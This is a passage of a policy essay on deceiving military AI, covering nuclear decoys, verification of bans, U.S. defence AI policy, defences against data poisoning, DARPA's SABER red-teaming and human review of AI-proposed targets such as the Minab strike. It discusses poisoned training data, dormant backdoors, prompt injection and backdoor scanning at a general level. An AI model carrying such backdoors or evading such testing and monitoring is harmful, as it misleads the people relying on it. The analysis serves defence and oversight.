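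RAND Europe's finding that attacks on AI may favour the offence is harder to accept as a general rule. European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* supports it, noting that such attacks often take less expertise and money than designing and training the AI. But the attacker also has to reach the right system and produce the right error at the right moment. Zhang and colleagues, also at RAND, found in 2022 that many attacks for hiding objects were infeasible in military operations. The offence probably has its greatest advantage against AI that reads public data or relies on an open-weight model. Even there, leaders may overestimate this advantage, and a leader who wrongly believes he can blind the enemy may start a war he would otherwise have avoided.

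Expert scenarios can reveal a dangerous sequence of events that planners had overlooked, or a decision on which allies would disagree, but they can't show how often that sequence would occur. Workshop participants know that nobody will die if they choose badly, and the people who write the scenario decide what information participants receive. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* presents its fictional scenarios as a way to help policymakers prepare for change, not to predict it. The agreement between RAND Europe and Kunertova is weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would be, since both worked with Western governments or NATO and drew on expert judgement about the same problem.

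### Deception that keeps nuclear forces hidden

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI could help prevent nuclear war by making deception more effective. A state can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive mainly because they are hard to find. In a paper on international security, OpenAI describes the survival of missile submarines as central to strategic stability. Some strategists fear that AI will combine satellite pictures, radar and sonar well enough to find all of these weapons and tempt a rival to destroy them in a surprise attack.

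Geist disputes this in his 2023 book. According to Karadeniz's 2025 review of the book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist thinks total awareness is unattainable because of the limits of reasoning under uncertainty. He also describes "fog-of-war machines", systems that would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy's surveillance. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents his argument as a more cautious alternative to the view that AI will make rivals' forces easy to destroy.

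A little deception might be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers, and its rival will attack only if it can find and destroy all of them. If the chance of finding each launcher doesn't depend on whether the others are found, the rival's chance of finding all 20 falls quickly as its surveillance gets worse.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Chance of finding all 20 |
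|---|---|
| 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 90% | 12% |

Assuming that the rival's chance of finding each launcher is independent is optimistic, because if all the launchers have the same camouflage and the rival learns to see through it, the rival may find them all at once.

The argument also depends on what the deceived side believes. Suppose the state adds 60 decoys. A rival that knows about the decoys but can't identify them has to plan for 80 targets, and will probably decide against attacking. But if its AI confidently mistakes 20 decoys for the real launchers, the rival may think it has found the entire force and attack. The real launchers would survive, but the deception would have helped cause the war it was meant to prevent. The state therefore wants its rival to know that it uses decoys, whereas an intelligence agency usually wants to keep its deceptions secret.

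The risk of war also depends on which AI the state deceives. Fooling the AI that searches for missile launchers protects the deceiver's ability to retaliate, while fooling the one that warns of incoming missiles makes the adversary fear losing its own. An adversary that discovers false data in its surveillance network may not know which effect the deceiver intended.

Even if Geist is right about nuclear war, smaller wars could become more likely. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* quotes the strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who argued in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb increased the possibility of limited war to the extent that it made full-scale war less likely. Leaders who felt sure that their hidden missiles would deter a nuclear attack might take more risks with conventional forces. An American special operations leader has warned that AI-enabled deception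 raises the chances of even a large conflict (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Defense One).

### Red lines and restraint

RAND Europe recommends that governments develop clear red lines, prepare responses and set up communication channels with competitors and adversaries. Kunertova agrees that NATO members need a shared understanding of when an attack on their AI would call for a response. But she would tell adversaries only that interfering with decision-support systems could have serious consequences, without revealing the exact thresholds.

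Ambiguity may work well enough for ordinary battlefield AI, because an adversary that doesn't know the limit may stay well below it. It is riskier for AI connected to nuclear command, where an adversary could exceed the limit without knowing it existed. NATO would also have to settle its own position before announcing one. Kunertova leaves open whether poisoning an adversary's data would count as an offensive cyber operation.

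A general ban on deceiving military AI would almost certainly fail. It would cover many decoys and much camouflage, which are lawful in war and which armies would not give up. It would also be nearly impossible to verify. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a poisoned dataset may look just like a clean one, and a backdoor may stay hidden until its trigger appears. To search a model properly, foreign inspectors would need white-box access, which is what an attacker most wants.

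The victim could not enforce such a ban reliably either. If states discovered a quarter of the violations against them and could prove who was responsible in a quarter of those cases, they could expose the violator only about 6% of the time. The victim might also keep quiet, because presenting its evidence would reveal how its AI worked or how it had caught the intruder.

A narrower promise not to interfere with AI used for nuclear warning and command would be no easier to verify, but states would have more reason to keep it. No government benefits if a rival wrongly concludes that nuclear missiles are on their way. The promise would be least reliable just before a deliberate first strike, when blinding the other side's warning systems would be most useful.

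The two sides would also have to agree on which systems the promise covered. Naming particular networks would show an attacker where to look, so the two sides might instead name functions, such as detecting missile launches. But if the promise protected every system that served a nuclear function, a state could connect its conventional targeting software to a protected network and claim protection for the software too. A workable agreement would probably have to discourage such connections.

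In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a modest precedent for a promise that nobody can verify. It does not prevent AI from supplying the information on which a human decides, so a deceived system could still mislead that person.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states rely on the threat of sabotage rather than on restraint. Under "mutually assured AI malfunction", as they call it, a state that tried to gain dominance through superintelligent AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. But states that expected sabotage might blame a rival whenever an important AI project failed by accident.

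Communication channels require less trust than a ban. A government whose drones had malfunctioned and were drifting towards the border could warn its rival by hotline, and the rival could check the warning against its own radar. A denial of sabotage would prove little, since a guilty government would deny it too. The American officers preparing to board the Chinese ship could also have asked Beijing about its cargo, but they might not have believed the answer, and the question would have warned the ship. Checking the chatbot's work first would have had neither drawback.

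## How should a state deploy AI that adversaries will try to deceive?

A state that learns how to deceive a rival's AI has to expect the rival to try the same thing. It can deploy its own AI more slowly, use it for lower-risk tasks, or pay for more checks, but each option has drawbacks. The United States has published much of its policy, which calls for both speed and security.

### Speed and testing in U.S. policy

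On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In his strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, he wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", roughly meaning AI that doesn't do quite what its users intend. He wants to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release and to eliminate "blockers" in testing and certification. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In the autumn he announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare, which C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes as an answer to a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology.

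President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), gives security more weight. He again ordered faster adoption, but he also called for rigorous testing and gave officials 120 days to write baseline security practices and standard test methods. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) saw a more cautious stance in this memorandum and in an executive order from the same week. But Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

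Congress had already put some security duties into law in December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on securing AI, and its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires security rules for AI contractors. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes provisions for the intelligence agencies on testing standards for common uses such as translation and object recognition. Congress was still negotiating the next defence act in November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, so these provisions are the latest of their kind.

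| Rule | Status | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum of October 2024 (NSM-25) | Rescinded in June 2026 | None now |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | In force | New models in use within 30 days |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | In force; test methods due in early October | Faster adoption with testing |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, 2023 | Update due in early September 2026 | "Appropriate" human judgment over the use of force |
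| Section 1512 | Law; policy due in mid-June, report to Congress due on 31 August | AI security policy, training and review |
| Section 1513 | Law; progress report due in mid-June, but no deadline for the rules themselves | Security rules for contractors |

The public record doesn't show whether the department met all of these deadlines. The board can't waive Sections 1512 and 1513, because they are statutes, but it might be able to waive some of the detailed rules officials write to carry them out. Section 1513 also requires the defense secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, so the law itself contains the same conflict.

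Both sections treat deception mainly as a cybersecurity problem. Together they list data poisoning, tampering, prompt injection and model theft, but not decoys or painted patterns. The lists are open-ended, so the department could cover such tricks anyway. But an enemy can paint a truck without breaking into a computer system, so a contractor could pass a strict cybersecurity inspection with a drone that fails to detect the truck.

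### Checking where the data came from

In joint guidance of May 2025, the U.S. cybersecurity agency advised owners to verify where their data comes from. An owner can do this with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The supplier calculates the hash and signs it, and the buyer calculates it again on delivery. If anyone has changed even one pixel in an image, the two hashes will differ.

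Checking a file's hash against the one the supplier signed takes little effort, but it proves only that the file hasn't changed since the supplier signed it. A mislabeled picture or a ten-year-old map can still pass this check. To catch those errors, someone has to check the data against real-world conditions, which is slow, or reject data of unknown origin, which leaves the model with fewer examples.

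The Pentagon already requires developers to keep some records when they write software with AI. The Department of War's *DoWI 8430.01* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, covers how the department develops and manages software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. A person must approve any AI-written change that affects safety or security. Developers of proprietary software may use only AI tools that meet the requirements in the Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*. If a model later turns out to have a backdoor, the department could use developers' records to find the code it wrote.

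Records are much less useful for a model trained on data from across the internet. *AI Forge*, a research plan shared by DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and two civilian agencies, calls guaranteeing the integrity of such data "likely intractable". It asks researchers to limit how much any suspect part of the data can influence the model.

A state can limit the effect of poisoned training data by splitting the data into 101 parts, training a separate model on each, and using the majority answer. Each poisoned example lands in only one part, so 20 of them can corrupt at most 20 models. If 80 of the 101 models would have answered "tank" without the poisoning, at least 60 still will, which is a majority. But the owner has to train 101 models, each on about 1% of the data, and each will probably be less accurate than a single model trained on all of it. The method also fails against an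 attacker who can plant thousands of examples.

### Testing like an enemy

DARPA's engineers spent six days preparing their robot, but a group of Marines needed one day to find tricks it was not prepared for. This is the main argument for adversarial testing by a red team. DARPA's *SABER* programme aims to build such a team for military AI. In describing the programme, DARPA says that attacks known from research have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings, and that the risks to AI on the battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown".

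SABER's team will attack a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs the programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, sensors, data flow or radio links. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team must consider effects on several sensors at once, and will receive different amounts of information about the target to show how much an attacker's knowledge matters.

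The programme doesn't appear to have published any results, which is understandable given its schedule of four months for planning, nine for the ground vehicle and another nine for the drone. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company that will develop physical attacks, announced a $4 million contract in May. If the planning stage began in February, the ground exercises would last until about March 2027. The department's 30-day target for new models applies in the meantime.

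Realistic testing takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, a team has to run it 299 times and see it fail every time, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. If each trial requires driving a real vehicle past a real drone, the team needs about ten drives a day for a month. The result covers only that attack on that version of the model. When a new version arrives after 30 days, the team may have to start again, although it could first use simulation to see which attacks still look promising.

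### Sensors, monitoring and fallback

A second sensor helps most when its failures are unrelated to the first one's. If a camera and a radar each independently miss 10% of vehicles, both will miss the same vehicle only 1% of the time. But if something also blocks both in 5% of encounters, such as a hill between them and the vehicle, the combined miss rate rises to about 6%, and a third sensor with the same weakness lowers it only to 5.1%. A buyer should look for a sensor in a different place, or one that works on a different principle, before adding more of the same kind. Extra sensors also add weight and cost, and someone has to decide what the system does when their readings conflict.

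The same reasoning applies to written sources. Three reports that copied one old database entry count as one source, but a language model summarising them may present them as three.

Once a system is in use, its owner can watch for changes in its performance. Suppose drones normally detect 90% of trucks, and soldiers drive ten known trucks past them every day. If the detection rate dropped to 70%, the army would have an 80% chance of noticing after about 25 truck passes, or two and a half days. This test would catch a faulty update or a change of season, but it would miss an enemy disguise that the army's own trucks don't have. Section 1513 calls for continuous monitoring and incident reports from the Pentagon's AI systems. NSPM-11 sensibly defines an AI incident to include both malfunctions and attacks, so staff can report a fault before they know its cause.

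A unit that has practised working without AI can switch off a system it no longer trusts. This also weakens any enemy attempt to make the unit distrust its AI, because a false alarm then slows the unit but doesn't stop it from fighting. The practice takes training time, and the unit has to keep people whose skills it rarely uses. If software scans 10,000 pictures an hour and 20 analysts can each read 30 an hour, the analysts can cover only 6% of the pictures by hand, so they need to know in advance which ones matter most. RAND Europe and Kunertova base their case for fallback systems on expert judgement, not on trials comparing units with and without them.

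### Human review and the strike on Minab

The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of U.S. targeting doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. If the officer monitoring such a system is too busy to stop a strike, it goes ahead, whereas a strike that needed the officer's approval would be delayed.

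Time pressure was already severe in the war with Iran. In November 2026, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Maven, the targeting system, helped U.S. forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If ten officers had done nothing but review targets for all 24 hours, they could have spent about 14 minutes on each. The actual review time may have been longer, because staff could have checked many targets before the war.

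Giving a reviewer more time helps only if the reviewer has something new to look at. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. A reviewer with fresh satellite pictures might catch 16, while one who only rereads the database entry the software used may catch none, even with an hour per target. The officers who nearly boarded the Chinese ship that spring avoided the mistake because someone went back to the underlying intelligence.

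On 28 February 2026, the day the war began, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Newsweek, press reports citing U.S. officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The reported causes did not include Iranian deception.

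The role of AI in the strike is disputed. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, published by Outlook India in September, reported that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon announced an investigation in the spring but had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the software proposed the school as a target, repeated an error people had made years earlier, or had no effect on the choice.

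If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, a hash would not have helped, because the record could have been out of date without anyone having altered it. A recent picture of the site, or a rule blocking strikes based on records past a certain age, would have been more likely to help. Such a rule would slow a campaign considerably. If 2% of the buildings on a list of 1,000 targets change use each year, about 96 entries will be wrong after five years, and finding them requires checking the whole list.

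Stale data also makes deception easy for an enemy. A headquarters staff that suspects its address is on an old list can move out quietly and leave the lights on so that the building still looks occupied.

### Who secures a commercial model

The armed forces buy much of their AI from companies that also sell to civilian customers. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* points out that the Army licenses Maven from Palantir and so has less reason to develop the skills needed to understand the system's risks. The article also cites experts who warn that commercial AI gives adversaries more ways to attack military systems.

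Section 1513 puts much of the burden of securing AI on suppliers. Its rules will apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under a contract with the department, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems. They don't cover a company that publishes an open-weight model without such a contract. A contractor who adapts that model would have to secure its own copy, but it could not inspect training that someone else had already finished. It could scan the model for backdoors, as the TrojAI teams did, but a clean scan would be weak evidence that the model has none.

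Under NSPM-11, the NSA's AI security centre and other agencies must form partnerships with willing developers, which may include shared threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff. The intelligence agencies must also draft template contract terms that reduce their dependence on suppliers' proprietary information, according to WilmerHale. Without some access to a supplier's data and methods, an agency has to test a model from the outside, much as an enemy would.

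NSPM-11 also tells agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from a supplier that withdraws its product or a hacker who sends a false update. But an urgent security fix may count as a material change, so officials will need a quick way to approve such fixes.

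The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how suddenly a supplier can become a problem. Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the company wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. C4ISRNET reports that an appeals court has since upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting. The Associated Press article mentions no evidence that anyone had tampered with the model.

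Such a break is less disruptive if the state has several suppliers, as NSPM-11 calls for. Using several suppliers also requires more testing, because each model has its own weaknesses.

### How fast to deploy

Hegseth's officials want to learn about AI systems by using them. Two of them wrote in an October letter about Project Agincourt, the effort to create the new command, that competitions, exercises and "combat performance" will decide which systems the military keeps, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They promised not to declare any system ready "on paper". There is a good argument for this approach, because enemies change their disguises within weeks and a laboratory test can be out of date before its results are written up. DARPA's *AI Forge* plan concedes that today's benchmarks don't credibly predict how AI agents perform in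 the real world.

Fixing an AI system's problems in use works for crashes, false alarms and other faults that users can see. It works much less well for successful deception, because the army may never learn that it was deceived. Suppose drones fly over 100 enemy trucks and miss 30, and the army later learns of only five of those. Its records will show five misses among 75 known trucks, or about 7%, when the true rate is 30%. A dormant backdoor leaves no record at all until the enemy uses it.

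Another approach is to limit AI to jobs in which deception is survivable. Let V be the benefit of using AI for a task, p the chance that an enemy deceives it, H the harm if he does, and c the share of that harm that the owner can prevent or undo. Using the AI makes sense if

V > p · (1 − c) · H

If V is 1, p is 1% and H is 1,000, the expected harm is 10 when nobody can correct the error, so the AI isn't worth using. If people can undo 95% of the harm (c is 95%), the expected harm falls to 0.5, so the AI is worth using. Testing and data checks lower p, while fallbacks and review raise c. The table applies this reasoning to some ordinary military tasks.

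| Task | If an enemy deceives the AI | Chance of correcting the error |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling truck repairs | Some trucks break down | Good, because mechanics will notice |
| Summarising foreign news | Analysts get a false picture | Fair, if they also read other sources |
| Choosing which drone video people watch | An enemy column goes unseen | Poor, unless people also watch a random sample |
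| Recommending a strike | Soldiers or civilians may die | Good before the strike if someone checks independently, none afterwards |

Limiting AI to safe tasks is difficult because its output can be reused for dangerous ones. The analyst who asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo was doing research, but the answer became the basis for a boarding operation. A limit on tasks would have to apply to the output as well as the software, for example through a label that stays on any text AI helped to write. Limits also have a military disadvantage. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads U.S. Special Operations Command, told a conference that he can imagine AI choosing targets, but only once people are confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend". An enemy with lower standards might let AI choose targets sooner.

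People who favor setting standards before purchase argue that a buyer has the most influence before it signs a contract. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for Section 1513, expects the section's purchasing rules to give suppliers a commercial reason to build in security from the start. The Institute for Law & AI considers the section and a framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses to be among the act's most important AI provisions.

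Standards take time, however. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC for AI?* that the certification scheme for defence contractors, which will incorporate the AI rules, became final only in the autumn of 2025. Standards can also reward paperwork, since a supplier may document every dataset and still deliver a drone that a cardboard box can fool, unless the standard includes physical tests by people trying to make the system fail.

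The armed forces could meet the 30-day target and still test seriously if they deployed each new model in stages. They could use it first for repair schedules and news summaries, then for sorting drone video, and connect it to weapons only after it had passed trials against a red team. They would then have to run and secure several versions at once, and the version connected to weapons would be the oldest, whose flaws an enemy has had the longest to study.
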